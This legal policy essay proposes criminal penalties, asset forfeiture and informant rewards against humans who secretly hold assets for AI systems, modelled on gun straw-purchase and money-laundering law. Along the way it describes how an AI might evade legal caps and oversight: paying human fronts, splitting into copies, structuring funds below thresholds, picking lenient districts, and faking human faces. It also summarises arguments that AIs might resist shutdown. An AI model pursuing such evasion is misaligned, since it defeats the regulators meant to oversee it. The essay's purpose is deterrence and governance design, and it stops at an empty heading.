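# Penalties and Whistleblower Rewards to Deter People from Fronting for AI Systems

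## What it means to front for an AI, and why the law might forbid it

Fronting for an AI system means holding assets or acting in one's own name while the AI secretly controls or benefits from the arrangement. The idea comes from a debate in which some legal scholars want AI systems to be able to own property and make contracts, subject to duties that limit the power they can build up. An AI could get around those limits by using a person as a front. One possible deterrent would combine criminal punishment for that person, confiscation of the hidden assets, and payments to whoever reports the arrangement. The law already uses all three against other kinds of concealment, such as buying guns on someone else's behalf and laundering money. Applying them together to AI is an inference from those laws.

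Suppose a future statute lets an AI system trade on its own account but bars it from owning more than $10 million. When the system reaches the limit, it pays a retired teacher $2,000 a month to open a brokerage account in his own name. A customer who owes the AI money pays the teacher instead, the AI picks the investments through his login, and he promises to move the money whenever the AI asks. After two years the account holds $3 million. The public record shows that the AI owns $10 million and the teacher owns $3 million, but the AI controls all $13 million.

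The teacher is the front, and the AI system is the AI principal. The $10 million limit is a cap, a term that also covers legal limits on an AI's computing power or activity. The $3 million are shielded assets because they are in the teacher's name and so do not count against the cap. Facilitator liability means that the law punishes the teacher for helping, separately from whatever it does to the AI for exceeding its limit.

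### Why some scholars want AI systems to own things

The most relevant argument here for letting AI systems own property is in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article by a law professor and a philosopher (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). They argue from human safety and set aside whether AI systems are conscious. They consider systems that can replace human labour across much of the economy, plan over long periods, and pursue goals that differ from ours.

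Under current law, the company that builds such a system owns it and has good reason to shut it down or retrain it as soon as a more obedient replacement is available. The AI expects this, so it has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma with made-up payoffs. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

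Ordinary courts could enforce small bargains between people and AIs, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for some computing power. A grand peace treaty would not help, because after a serious breach no court would be left to enforce it. In the model, each small exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the exchanges can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 of them, each side's total passes the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring. An AI needs contract rights to make these bargains, property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue for damage so that people cannot threaten it into bad terms.

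The model leaves out discounting, the ordinary preference for having things sooner. If each round is worth even 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of 3s adds up to only 3,000, and attacking becomes the better choice. Salib and Goldstein write that including discounting would generally just mean more rounds, which therefore seems too hasty. The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument does depend on very patient AI systems or large gains from trade. It also depends on humans having something worth selling. Salib and Goldstein think we might, even to an AI that is better than us at everything, if the AI is short of something people don't need to stay alive, such as chips. The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need that too.

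### The duties, and what a front does to them

Salib and Goldstein accept that property could make some AI systems more dangerous. A system that already poses a moderate threat could use its wealth to grow so strong that it neither fears a fight nor needs to trade. They propose legal duties for AI systems that are meant to prevent this. One would forbid an AI to improve its own capabilities without human oversight, and another would forbid it to invest in weapons or political influence. To help regulators catch breaches, an AI might also have to disclose information to them, log what it used its computing power for, and hand over copies of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They would also deny AI systems a comprehensive right to privacy, since a system could use it to develop new abilities in secret.

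These duties can be enforced only because an AI with property has something to lose. A court can fine it or bar it from a market. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much closer the breach brought the AI to being ungovernable, because the breach will often have caused no measurable harm yet. They also warn that excessive penalties could harm lawful trade.

A front weakens all of this. The teacher can buy things the AI may not, such as computing power or a stake in an arms maker. His account does not appear in the AI's disclosures. And a court can collect a fine only from assets it knows belong to the AI, so the more money fronts hold, the less the AI has at stake when it breaks a rule. This last problem looks like the most serious, since the whole scheme depends on the AI having something to lose. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, quotes the researchers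 Hadfield and Koh as saying that if people are to sue AI agents, the agents will need assets in their own name that a court can seize.

Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI without any rights could still try to gain resources by persuading people to help it or by making them promises. They are answering the objection that rights might turn a harmless AI into a dangerous one, and they reply that an AI able to recruit people this way was never that easy to control. Their reply is fair, but it also implies that an AI could gain power through human helpers under any legal regime, and that rules that apply only to the AI leave those helpers free to continue.

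### Is there a cap at all?

The duties just described restrict what an AI may do with its money, but not how much it may have. The $10 million cap is therefore a hypothetical variant of the scheme. Its practical advantage is that a regulator can check an AI's balance more easily than it can determine what the money is for.

Salib and Goldstein's own reasoning can support letting AI systems own property without a cap. They argue that AI systems still have an incentive to cooperate even when they become rich and very capable. The better an AI is at the work it values most, the more it gives up by doing chores itself, and the more reason it has to hire people for them. Cooperation breaks down only when the AI would lose almost nothing by fighting or has nothing to gain from trade, so on this view the law should not limit wealth as such.

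The payoffs in their model strengthen this worry. Trade beats attack in the model because the total keeps growing past 5,000. If a cap stopped the AI at 4,000, attack would again have the higher payoff. A cap on holdings is less restrictive than a cap on lifetime earnings, because the AI can spend what it earns on its own projects and keep trading. But an AI that was saving for something large would gain nothing from another honest contract once it reached the cap. It would then have a strong motive to look for a front, or to do something worse. If there is a cap, it should probably be high.

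### What the law says now

AI systems cannot own property because they are not legal persons in the United States. Salib and Goldstein explain that an AI therefore cannot make an enforceable contract, and that its owner may take whatever it earns and forbid any deal that does not benefit the owner. Some person or company already holds whatever an AI controls. If an AI runs a brokerage account today, the account belongs to the customer whose name is on it. Nobody can yet front for an AI the way the teacher does, because there is no AI property to hide and no cap to evade.

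Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers the reverse of fronting. He imagines a human owner who hides behind an automated tax-filing service and cannot be traced. The service pays no tax, so it undercuts competitors that do. Fagan suggests bounties as one remedy, but they would go to people who take custody of ownerless AI systems and put them to use, not to informants.

Several American states are moving to permanently rule out ownership by AI systems. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary from September, counts bills against AI personhood in 12 states since 2022. Four are law: Idaho's from 2022, North Dakota's from 2023, Utah's from 2024 and now Tennessee's. The Idaho bill predates ChatGPT and dealt with AI almost in passing, alongside animals and environmental entities. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, Tennessee's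 bill became Public Chapter 781 on April 28, 2026, and excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person".

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to real estate, financial accounts or digital assets, and from serving as company officers or directors. It would attribute everything an AI generates or manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* page shows the bill in a House committee, with no later step completed.

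Missouri legislators tried something similar. LegiList's *SB 1474* (2026) summarises a bill that would deny AI systems title to property and attribute their assets to people or organisations. A second bill, SB 1012, got as far as a House committee in May, where the technology trade group NetChoice opposed it in *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (Bos, 2026). Neither bill seems to have passed. According to Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026), a thin source, the only AI provision to pass that session was a ban on advertising AI as a therapist.

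The Ohio bill contains no offence or penalty for a person who holds assets on an AI's behalf. Its closest provision is a civil remedy that lets claimants reach past a company structure if somebody used it to obscure or deflect liability for harm an AI caused. The teacher did not develop or deploy the AI, and arguably does not operate it, so under the bill's rule on assets the $3 million would probably belong to whoever does, who could then try to recover it from him. A state with such a law does not need a wealth cap. But if a capable system recruited helpers anyway, the bill would give prosecutors no new charge to bring against them.

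AI Frontiers prefers narrower measures, such as banning AIs only from voting, or only from using bank accounts or the stock market. A ban on bank accounts would create demand for fronts more directly than a wealth cap does, because an AI would need a front to hold even its first dollar, rather than only once it had grown rich.

### The algorithmic corporation

A cap is also hard to apply because AI systems are hard to count. An AI system can copy itself, merge with other systems or vanish within minutes. If the law allowed each AI $10 million, an AI could get around the cap by splitting into a thousand, which together would be allowed $10 billion.

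*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Identifiable humans would own it, and AI systems would run it. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to a managing AI, which could pass on narrower permissions to other AI systems. An act would legally count as the corporation's only if it carried the certificate.

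The certificate lets the law look for a human behind each action. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to be able to identify a stable AI actor with coherent goals, so that a fine falls on the system that misbehaved and not on a bystander. They expect A-corps to become such actors without anyone designing them to. An A-corp would hold the money and computing power that its managing AI needs, so the manager would share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and disappear.

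An owner named in a public register is not a front, but fronting would still occur in other ways. The AI could keep money outside its A-corp, in the teacher's account. Or one AI, or several with the same goals, could run a dozen A-corps under a dozen friendly owners, each corporation well below the cap. Every certificate would be genuine, and every register entry would name a real person. The selection process that Arbel and colleagues describe would not expose this, since managers with shared goals have no reason to inform on one another. Banks and other counterparties would have to catch some of these arrangements through identity checks.

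### Using an AI, representing one, and fronting for one

Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to invest her savings, gives it complete discretion, and understands none of its trades. She is still using the agent for her own ends, because she keeps the gains and can withdraw the money or dismiss the agent at any time. A law against fronting that covered her would also cover a lot of ordinary business.

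A person can also act for an AI openly, as in "proxy agency", where a human signs, pays or holds property as the AI's declared representative. Brensing proposes a similar corporate arrangement, in which an AI runs an operating company inside a holding company through which a natural person keeps a veto and the power to shut the system down. He reports that a pilot using European limited companies is under development. Such schemes keep the assets visible, so a regulator can count them towards a cap and a court can seize them.

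Truth Terminal is a chatbot whose creator manages its cryptocurrency. It would count as one of these open arrangements as long as the creator is candid about whose purposes the money serves. The legal question hardly arises for now, because the chatbot cannot own the coins and some person or company owns them instead.

Fronting requires both concealment and an AI that controls or benefits from the assets. The teacher's arrangement meets both conditions. Someone who gives away her own money because a chatbot persuaded her meets neither. If the teacher tells his broker about the AI but not the agency that enforces the cap, it is unclear whether he has concealed it, so a statute would have to name the authority he must tell. The woman with the savings might also drift toward fronting. If her agent does well, she might stop making withdrawals and, over some years, come to spend the money only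 as the agent suggests. She would have received no payment and made no promise, and she might honestly deny that anything had changed. A law could require proof of an agreement to hold assets for the AI, which would exclude her but still cover the teacher.

The deterrent to arrangements like the teacher's has three parts: punishment for the human, loss of the assets, and rewards for people who report the arrangement. Salib and Goldstein aim their penalties at the AI, so punishing the human is an addition to their scheme, and it gives the teacher a reason to refuse the $2,000 a month. Taking the $3 million penalizes the AI principal, which may not care whether the teacher goes to prison. The rewards are there because otherwise nobody in the story has a reason to complain. The teacher and the AI both gain from silence, and the broker sees an ordinary customer. The state may never learn of the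 arrangement unless someone who knows about it, perhaps an accountant, a former spouse or the teacher himself, finds it worthwhile to report it.

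## The firearms straw-purchase model

American gun law has long punished people who do roughly what the teacher does. Federal law bars people with felony convictions, among others, from having guns and requires licensed dealers to check each buyer. In a straw purchase, someone who can pass the check buys a gun for someone else while claiming to be the actual buyer.

Suppose a man with a felony conviction wants a pistol. He gives his girlfriend $500 and tells her which model to buy. At the shop she shows photo identification and fills in Form 4473, the federal form for sales by licensed dealers. One question on it is whether she is the actual buyer. According to a warning beside the question, she is not the actual buyer if she is acquiring the gun on behalf of another person, and the dealer then cannot sell it to her. She answers yes, and by lying she has already committed a crime. She passes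 the dealer's background check because her record is clean, and she hands the pistol to her boyfriend in the car park. The dealer's file names only her.

### The four offences

Until 2022 federal prosecutors relied mainly on two offences that punish the lie. Congress then added two that punish the purchase and the transfer.

| Section of Title 18 | What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum prison term |
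|---|---|---|
| 922(a)(6) | A knowingly false statement, intended or likely to deceive a licensed dealer, about a fact material to the lawfulness of the sale | 10 years |
| 924(a)(1)(A) | A knowingly false statement about information that a dealer must keep in its records | 5 years |
| 932 (from 2022) | Buying a gun for another person, with knowledge or reasonable cause to believe that this person may not have one, plans a serious crime with it, or plans to pass it to someone of either kind | 15 years, or 25 if the buyer knew or had reasonable cause to believe that somebody would use the gun in a felony, terrorism or drug trafficking |
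| 933 (from 2022) | Transferring or receiving a gun, with knowledge or reasonable cause to believe that the recipient commits a felony by having it | 15 years |

The Justice Department describes the 2022 Bipartisan Safer Communities Act as the first standalone federal statute designed to target gun trafficking and straw purchasing. Under section 932, a girlfriend who buys a pistol for her boyfriend need not have lied to anyone, so the offence also covers purchases from private sellers who don't use a form. The prosecutor can succeed by showing that she had good reason to believe he was a felon, even if she didn't know it. FindLaw's *Straw purchasing of firearms* reproduces the longer prison terms, and the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* allows a fine of up to twice the gross proceeds. The U.S. Code's *Trafficking in firearms* (2023) also makes the boyfriend liable for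 receiving the pistol.

Unlike the older offences, section 932 applies only if the person the gun is bought for is barred from having one or has criminal plans. Somebody who buys for a friend with a clean record and an innocent purpose does not break section 932, whatever she wrote on the form, but she may still have broken the two older sections under a 2014 Supreme Court decision.

### Abramski v. United States

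In 2009 Bruce Abramski bought a Glock 19 pistol in Collinsville, Virginia, for his uncle, who had already sent him a cheque for it. He stated on the purchase form that he was the actual buyer. The Christian Science Monitor's *Split Supreme Court shoots down 'straw' gun purchases* reports that he later transferred the pistol to his uncle at a licensed dealer. Both men could lawfully own a gun. Agents discovered the purchase only because they found the uncle's receipt while searching Abramski's home over a different crime.

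The Supreme Court upheld Abramski's convictions under both of the older sections by five votes to four. Kagan (2014) wrote for the majority in *Abramski v. United States* that the law makes a dealer check a buyer's identity and criminal record before a sale, and that this check is useless if the dealer performs it on a messenger. MPR News' *Supreme Court rules on 'straw purchaser' law* (2014) quotes her as saying that anyone except "true numbskulls" who wanted a gun for crime would hire a straw to avoid a paper trail.

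On this reasoning, Abramski's lie was material because the dealer could not lawfully have sold him the gun if it had known he was not the true buyer. The dealer had never met the uncle or run a background check on him, and it did not matter that he would have passed one. The second conviction was even easier to support. Dealers must keep the completed form in their records, so Kagan held that a false answer to the question about the actual buyer violates section 924(a)(1)(A).

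Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, thought that the buyer is the person at the counter. If a father sends his son out for milk and eggs, he wrote, nobody would say that the shop sold them to the father. In the Federalist Society's summary of his opinion, the statute covers only the initial sale, not other ways in which a gun soon ends up with someone else. The federal firearms agency itself once considered it lawful to buy a gun for another eligible person. Scalia probably has the stronger argument about ordinary English, but his reading would make the background check largely ineffective. A legislature that wanted Kagan's result for AI systems should write it into the statute rather than rely on a one-vote majority in court.

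The case matters for an AI below its cap. Suppose the AI owns $6 million openly and the teacher holds another $3 million for it. The total is below the $10 million limit, so the AI could have held everything in its own name. If the law forbids a broker to open an account without knowing whose money it is, the teacher's false declaration would still be material by Kagan's reasoning, because the broker has checked the teacher and knows nothing about the AI.

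There is also a practical reason to punish the teacher. If fronting were lawful below the cap, a prosecutor would have to prove the AI's total wealth on the day of the declaration, including assets held by other fronts, which nobody can find. The dissent still has some force, because the teacher concealed something that would have been legal in the open. This is a reason to set a lower maximum sentence when the AI is under its cap, just as the maximum is five years for a false entry in a dealer's records and fifteen for buying for a felon.

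### What happens to straw purchasers

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces these laws, surveyed its agents about 9,708 gun-trafficking investigations opened between 2017 and 2021 and closed by March 2023. The agents could identify how the guns reached the illegal market in 8,373 of them. According to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used*, 39.5 per cent of those cases involved straw purchasers, and the share rose from 38.1 per cent in 2017 to 42.6 per cent in 2021. These figures cover only cases that ATF investigated, so they do not measure how many straw purchases went unnoticed.

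ATF's *Investigation Outcomes* reports that agents referred at least one suspect to federal prosecutors in 3,873 of the same investigations. The prosecutors accepted 2,414 cases, about a quarter of all the investigations. State and local prosecutors accepted a larger share of their referrals, 1,378 of 1,543 cases. ATF thinks the difference was partly because federal law then had no charge aimed directly at straw purchasing or trafficking.

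ATF's *Characteristics of Firearm Traffickers, End Users, and Defendants* reports that agents identified 4,333 individual straw purchasers. Agents recommended a charge under section 922(a)(6) against 1,073 people and one under section 924(a)(1)(A) against 662. Some people may have faced both, so the total is at most 1,735 people, or about two for every five straw purchasers. The comparison is rough because some straw purchasers will have faced a conspiracy charge instead, and a felon who lies about his own record also breaks section 922(a)(6).

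About 74 per cent of the defendants convicted in these investigations went to prison, for a median of 37 months, and another 17 per cent got probation. Those figures cover every kind of trafficking defendant. Straw purchasers probably got lighter sentences than the median, since the most common charge was possession of a gun by a felon, which ATF says carries heavier penalties than most trafficking charges. TRAC, a research group that publishes federal court data, gives a median of 48 months for July 2025, but that figure is broader still, covering every conviction from an ATF-led investigation.

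Prosecutors took up the 2022 offences quickly. About 16 months after the law passed, 80 of 207 defendants faced the straw-purchasing charge, according to a Washington Post report summarised in NCJA's *Feds charge 250 people under new law on gun trafficking*. After two years, the Justice Department had charged 525 defendants in 280 cases under the two offences together. The Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *On Fourth Anniversary of Bipartisan Gun Safety Law's Passage* (2026) reports 1,065 people charged and more than 320 convicted by March 31, 2026. This count seems to leave out section 932, the straw-purchasing offence, because Gillibrand (2025) says she tracks section 933, the trafficking offence. It therefore can't be treated as an update to the 525 figure, and it doesn't show how many straw purchasers have been charged or convicted under the new law.

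The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Few Individuals Denied Firearms Purchases Are Prosecuted* (2018) that about 112,000 federal background checks ended in denial in fiscal year 2017, and that federal prosecutors had brought 12 cases. These figures cover people who failed the check, so they don't measure straw purchasing, where the buyer is usually recruited because she can pass it.

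### Whether enforcement reduces straw purchasing

*Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers on the supply of new guns to criminals* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) is one of the better-known studies of pressure on dealers. It examined Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, where undercover police staged illegal purchases at suspect shops and lawsuits against the dealers followed. The researchers counted the guns that police recovered in crimes within a year of retail sale, before and after the stings, in these cities and in comparison cities. The flow of such new guns fell abruptly in Chicago, by about 46 per cent. It fell gradually in Detroit and did not change significantly in Gary. The comparison cities had no drop at the same time.

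Three cities is a small sample, and the stings coincided with lawsuits and publicity, so the study cannot show which of them worked. It also did not test whether longer sentences deter buyers. Still, the Chicago result makes sense, because a city has a limited number of gun shops, each with a licence to lose, while most of the many people who might buy a gun for a boyfriend will never hear about a change in the maximum penalty. If fronting works the same way, pressure on brokers and exchanges could deter more of it than harsher sentences for teachers.

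### Why the cases are hard

A straw purchaser needs a record clean enough to pass the background check, so police have little reason to watch her. When agents could describe a trafficker's background, the most common entry was no known criminal activity, at 37 per cent. The share is presumably higher among straw purchasers alone.

Straw purchases often involve no payment that investigators could trace. ATF looked at 1,327 traffickers whose relationship with their straw purchasers was known. In 59 per cent of cases they were friends, sometimes through another friend, and in 25 per cent they were romantic partners or spouses. Agents recorded a financial tie in only 10 per cent. An AI has no relatives or old friends to ask, so it would probably have to pay more often, although some people might front for it out of attachment to a chatbot. Regular payments of, say, $2,000 a month are easier to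 detect than favours.

The hardest thing to prove is what the buyer intended at the moment of sale. Suppose a woman buys a pistol and gives it to her brother a week later. She told the truth on the form if she bought it for herself and then disliked it, but she lied if she meant it for him all along, and the paperwork is the same either way. Abramski's prosecutors had a cheque that he had received before the purchase. When two people who live together make the arrangement in conversation and pay in cash, there may be no such evidence.

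When ATF agents gave a reason for not referring an investigation to federal prosecutors, the reason was insufficient evidence in 46 per cent of cases. In another 36 per cent, agents had found a violation, but it fell below the local prosecutor's threshold, such as a minimum number of guns. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* reports an average of 11.4 guns per straw-purchase case, but a few large cases can raise an average, and 57 per cent of all trafficking investigations involved five guns or fewer.

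Prosecution thresholds would be a bigger problem with AI systems than with gun traffickers. Prosecutors would presumably set a threshold in dollars, and an AI that worked it out could spread its money over many accounts just below it. A gun trafficker mostly has to use people he knows, but an AI that recruits online could also look for fronts in districts where prosecutors accept fewer cases. Federal prosecutors in southern Indiana accepted 12 of the 45 trafficking cases that ATF referred to them, while those in northern West Virginia accepted 48 of 56.

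### A draft offence for AI fronting

An offence on the pattern of the gun statutes might read as follows.

> A person commits an offence if, in answer to a question that this Act requires an institution to ask, the person declares that no AI system controls or benefits from an asset in the person's name, knowing that one does so under an agreement or understanding with the person. It is no defence that the AI system could lawfully have held the asset itself.

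The declaration has to answer a precise question. If the broker asks only whether the teacher is the owner, the teacher can say he thought he was, because the account is in his name. The broker should ask whether, under any agreement or understanding, an AI system decides what happens to the asset or stands to receive it or its proceeds. A teacher who answers truthfully makes no false declaration, so the law would have to require the broker to inform the agency that enforces the cap.

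Whether the declaration is false depends on what "control" and "benefit" mean. An AI controls the account if the teacher has agreed to follow its instructions, or has agreed not to interfere while it moves the money itself. The woman who lets an agent invest her savings has agreed to neither. An AI benefits if it has a claim on the money or if the teacher has promised to spend the money on its purposes. Either control or benefit should be enough to make the declaration false, because otherwise an AI could leave every investment decision to the teacher and collect the proceeds ten years later.

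Someone who buys a gun as a genuine gift counts as its actual buyer on Form 4473, and an AI fronting law would need a similar exception for money that an AI gives someone unconditionally. People would abuse this exception. For example, the teacher could call the $3 million a gift even if there was an unspoken expectation that he would give it back. The draft includes the word "understanding" to cover this case, but a jury would have to infer the understanding from his behavior.

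The last sentence of the draft settles materiality by adopting the result in Abramski. The draft also borrows from section 924(a)(1)(A), since the offence depends on a false answer to a question that the institution had to ask. A mistake about a minor detail, such as which version of an AI model runs the account, would not be an offence.

The prosecutor would have to prove that the teacher knew an AI was behind the arrangement. Courts might accept wilful blindness instead, as they do in money-laundering cases, but someone who honestly believed he was working for a human investor would be innocent. A second, more serious offence could apply when the front knows or has reasonable cause to believe that the AI is over its cap or that the law bars it from owning the asset. Section 932 is the model for that lower standard of proof about the other party. If legislators also copied the gun penalties,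 the basic offence would carry five or ten years in prison and the more serious one fifteen.

### Where nobody asks

The draft works only where some institution has to ask the question. Gun law has the same limitation. Federal law does not require private sellers to use Form 4473, and unlicensed private dealers were the largest channel in ATF's survey, at 40.7 per cent of cases, slightly ahead of straw purchasers. An AI could likewise avoid brokers by having its front keep cryptocurrency in a wallet that no company manages, lend money privately, or stockpile computer chips in a warehouse.

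Congress partly closed this gap for guns with section 932, which punishes the purchase itself. A fronting law could likewise punish anyone who knowingly holds assets for an AI in secret, whether or not they signed a declaration. Without a declaration, prosecutors would lack the most convenient evidence, a signed false statement.

The gun model also has no central tally. Dealers keep the forms, and investigators trace a recovered gun back through them one sale at a time. The 2022 law specifies that its new offences do not allow a federal register of guns, owners or sales. Separate records can work for a rule about who may have a gun, but a cap applies to a total. Truthful declarations held by forty different brokers would not reveal that an AI had passed $10 million. Some agency would have to collect them in one place, which Congress has deliberately avoided for guns.

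### An offence that lasts for years

The girlfriend buys the gun in an afternoon, but the teacher fronts for the AI system for as long as he holds the money. This difference affects how a prosecutor could build a case against him.

Most federal gun offences have a five-year limitation period, which starts with the violation. If the teacher's only offence were the false answer on the day he opened the account, he could not be prosecuted after five years, even if he still held the $3 million. Legislators could make holding the money a continuing offence, so that the period would not start until he gave it up. They would have to do so expressly, because the Supreme Court warned in *Toussie v. United States* (1970) against treating a crime as continuing unless the statute clearly requires it.

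Asking the question again every year seems better. Each false answer would be a new offence with its own five years. Unlike a form signed once at the start, an annual question would also cover people who opened an account honestly and later agreed to work for an AI. The drawback is that a teacher who wanted to tell the truth in the third year would be confessing to two earlier lies, so he would keep lying unless the law offered him some leniency.

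The longer the arrangement lasts, the more evidence the prosecutor has. After two years there are 24 payments of $2,000, a history of logins, and perhaps hundreds of trades that the teacher cannot explain, so a jury no longer has to guess what he was thinking on one afternoon. But he and the AI also have two years to prepare an innocent explanation, such as a backdated loan or a contract for investment advice, and much of the evidence of who gave the orders would be in the AI's own records.

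The effect on detection is harder to judge. ATF says that police usually learn of a trafficking scheme only when they recover one of its guns in a crime. Among 11,083 recovered guns for which ATF could determine the time since the last known sale, 39 per cent were recovered within a year of that sale and 58 per cent within three years, well inside the limitation period. Police would not discover a brokerage account fronted for an AI system in this way.

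On the other hand, the teacher has to avoid discovery every year. If the chance of discovery were 5 per cent a year and each year were independent of the last, the cumulative chance would be 23 per cent after five years and 40 per cent after ten. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and assuming independence overstates the cumulative chance, since an arrangement that has survived one review by the broker will probably survive the next one like it. Discovery may be more likely to happen because more people learn about the arrangement as the years pass.

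## The anti-money-laundering model

Police can trace a recovered gun to a straw purchaser, but no such evidence will lead them to the teacher's brokerage account, so a law against fronting needs somebody to look for suspicious accounts. American money-laundering law gives that job to gatekeepers such as banks and brokers, which must check who their customers are and report suspicious activity. While a straw purchaser commits a crime by lying or by buying a gun for the wrong person, a launderer commits one by dealing with money he knows came from a crime, even if he never signed a form.

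### The offences

| Section | What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1956 | A financial transaction in the proceeds of a listed crime, by someone who knows that the money comes from some felony and who either intends to promote a listed crime or knows that the purpose is to conceal the money's nature, location, source, ownership or control | 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 1957 | A knowing transaction of more than $10,000, through a financial institution, in property that comes from a listed crime | 10 years |
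| 18 U.S.C. 1960 | Knowingly running a money-transmitting business that lacks a required state licence or federal registration, or that carries money the operator knows to be criminal | 5 years |
| 31 U.S.C. 5324 | Splitting up transactions in order to avoid a required report, such as a bank's report of a cash deposit above $10,000 | 5 years, or 10 if it accompanies another federal crime or a pattern of illegal activity above $100,000 in a year |

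The *Money Laundering Control Act of 1986* created section 1956. Suppose an AI system cheats a customer out of $50,000 and has him send the money to the teacher, who knows about the fraud. If the teacher passes the money through his cousin's account to hide whose it is, he commits concealment laundering. If he spends it on servers for the next fraud, he commits promotional laundering. The Sixth Circuit's jury instructions require intent for promotional laundering, but only knowledge of the transaction's purpose for concealment laundering. According to the law firm Combs Waterkotte, the maximum fine is $500,000 or twice the value of the property, whichever is greater.

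If the teacher instead uses the money to buy a $20,000 car in his own name, paying by bank transfer, he hides nothing, but he still breaks section 1957. The maximum sentence is ten years per count, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. Section 1960 applies only to a business, so it probably wouldn't cover one teacher with one account, but it could cover a recruiter who moved money between an AI and thirty teachers for a fee.

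Concealment laundering requires more than hiding money. In *Cuellar v. United States* (2008), police found about $81,000 under the floor of a car heading for Mexico. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the driver's conviction because prosecutors had shown how he hid the cash, but not that the trip was meant to disguise where it came from or who owned it. A front would find this defence hard to use, since the arrangement exists to disguise who owns or controls the assets.

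### When the money is clean

The teacher in the original example has not laundered money, because laundering requires an underlying crime and the AI earned its $3 million from customers who got what they paid for. PolicyRisk describes the qualifying crimes as a long list of serious offences, including drug trafficking, fraud, bribery and smuggling. For laundering law to cover the teacher, a legislature would have to make it a crime to exceed the cap, or to hide assets to evade it, and add that crime to the list.

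Even this might not be enough, because "proceeds" means property gained from illegal activity, and the AI would have earned the same fees if it had declared them. Tax evasion raises the same problem, since an evader may have earned his whole salary honestly, and Congress left ordinary tax evasion off the list. A fronting statute should therefore specify that whatever a front receives under a secret arrangement with an AI counts as proceeds.

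Section 1956 also covers anyone who moves funds into or out of the United States with the intent to promote a listed crime, even if the funds did not come from a crime. If hiding assets from the cap were a listed crime, the section would cover the AI's lawful earnings when a foreign customer paid them to the teacher.

A laundering charge with a 20-year maximum could also be disproportionate. Nearly every fronting arrangement involves transfers that disguise ownership, so a prosecutor could charge almost any front with laundering and ignore the lower maximum for a false declaration. Justice Scalia raised a similar worry in *United States v. Santos* (2008), where prosecutors had treated an illegal lottery's payments to its own winners as laundering. A fronting law could reserve the laundering charge for people who help to move the assets on, so that the teacher would face only the declaration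 charge.

Structuring, the offence in section 5324, may be the better model because it can involve legal money. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno a large gambling debt and went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each, so that no bank would report him. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year.

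An equivalent rule for AI systems would forbid anyone to divide an AI's assets among several holders to stay below a reporting threshold. It would cover a recruiter who gave each of thirty teachers $90,000 because brokers had to report accounts of $100,000. It would rarely cover the teachers, who might each know of only one account.

### Wilful blindness

A front who never asks whom he is working for can still be guilty. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company had bought an SEB fryer locally that had no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The Court held, eight to one, that the company could not escape liability by avoiding the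 answer in this way.

Under this test, a person is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. Prosecutors must prove both. Carelessness is not enough, nor is recklessness, which means going ahead despite a known risk. Global-Tech was a civil case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, and lower courts now use its test in criminal trials.

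Suppose the teacher's contact says he is Marcus, an investor in Singapore, and answers every message within two seconds at any hour. The teacher comes to think Marcus is probably an AI. When Marcus offers to explain who owns the money, the teacher asks him not to. The teacher then meets both requirements, though he would meet neither if he had never wondered whether Marcus was an AI. He would also have a good defence if he had asked for a video call and seen a convincing human face, which an AI system could generate. Because an AI can easily supply false reassurance, honest mistakes are likely to be more common than in ordinary laundering.

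Courts face the same question with money mules, people who move illicit money through their own accounts for someone else. The FBI distinguishes mules who don't know they are doing this, such as victims of romance scams, from those who ignore warning signs and those who take part knowingly. A jury can infer knowledge, or wilful blindness, if a mule lied to bank staff, opened new accounts after banks closed the old ones, or carried on after a police warning. Professionals can be convicted on similar reasoning. Arbel and colleagues' examples of wilful blindness include *United States v. Ravenell* (2023), in which an appeal court upheld a Baltimore defence lawyer's conviction for conspiring to launder money.

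### Warning letters before prosecution

Most mules never go to court. American agencies usually begin by warning them in a letter that their account has carried fraud money and that continuing may be a crime. The agencies reserve civil action and prosecution for people who persist or who knew from the start. In a campaign in late 2021, the Justice Department dealt with about 4,750 mules, mostly by letter. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in December 2023 that its annual operation had identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters and led to 1,013 arrests, fewer than one for every ten mules.

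A police letter to a money mule costs very little and creates evidence, because a mule who carries on after reading it can hardly claim ignorance. A letter to someone fronting for an AI could also offer a short period in which to declare the account. But the front might show the letter to the AI, which could empty the account within minutes. A mule's account is often empty by the time the police write, but a front's may hold millions, so the agency would have to freeze the assets before sending the letter.

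### What gatekeepers must do

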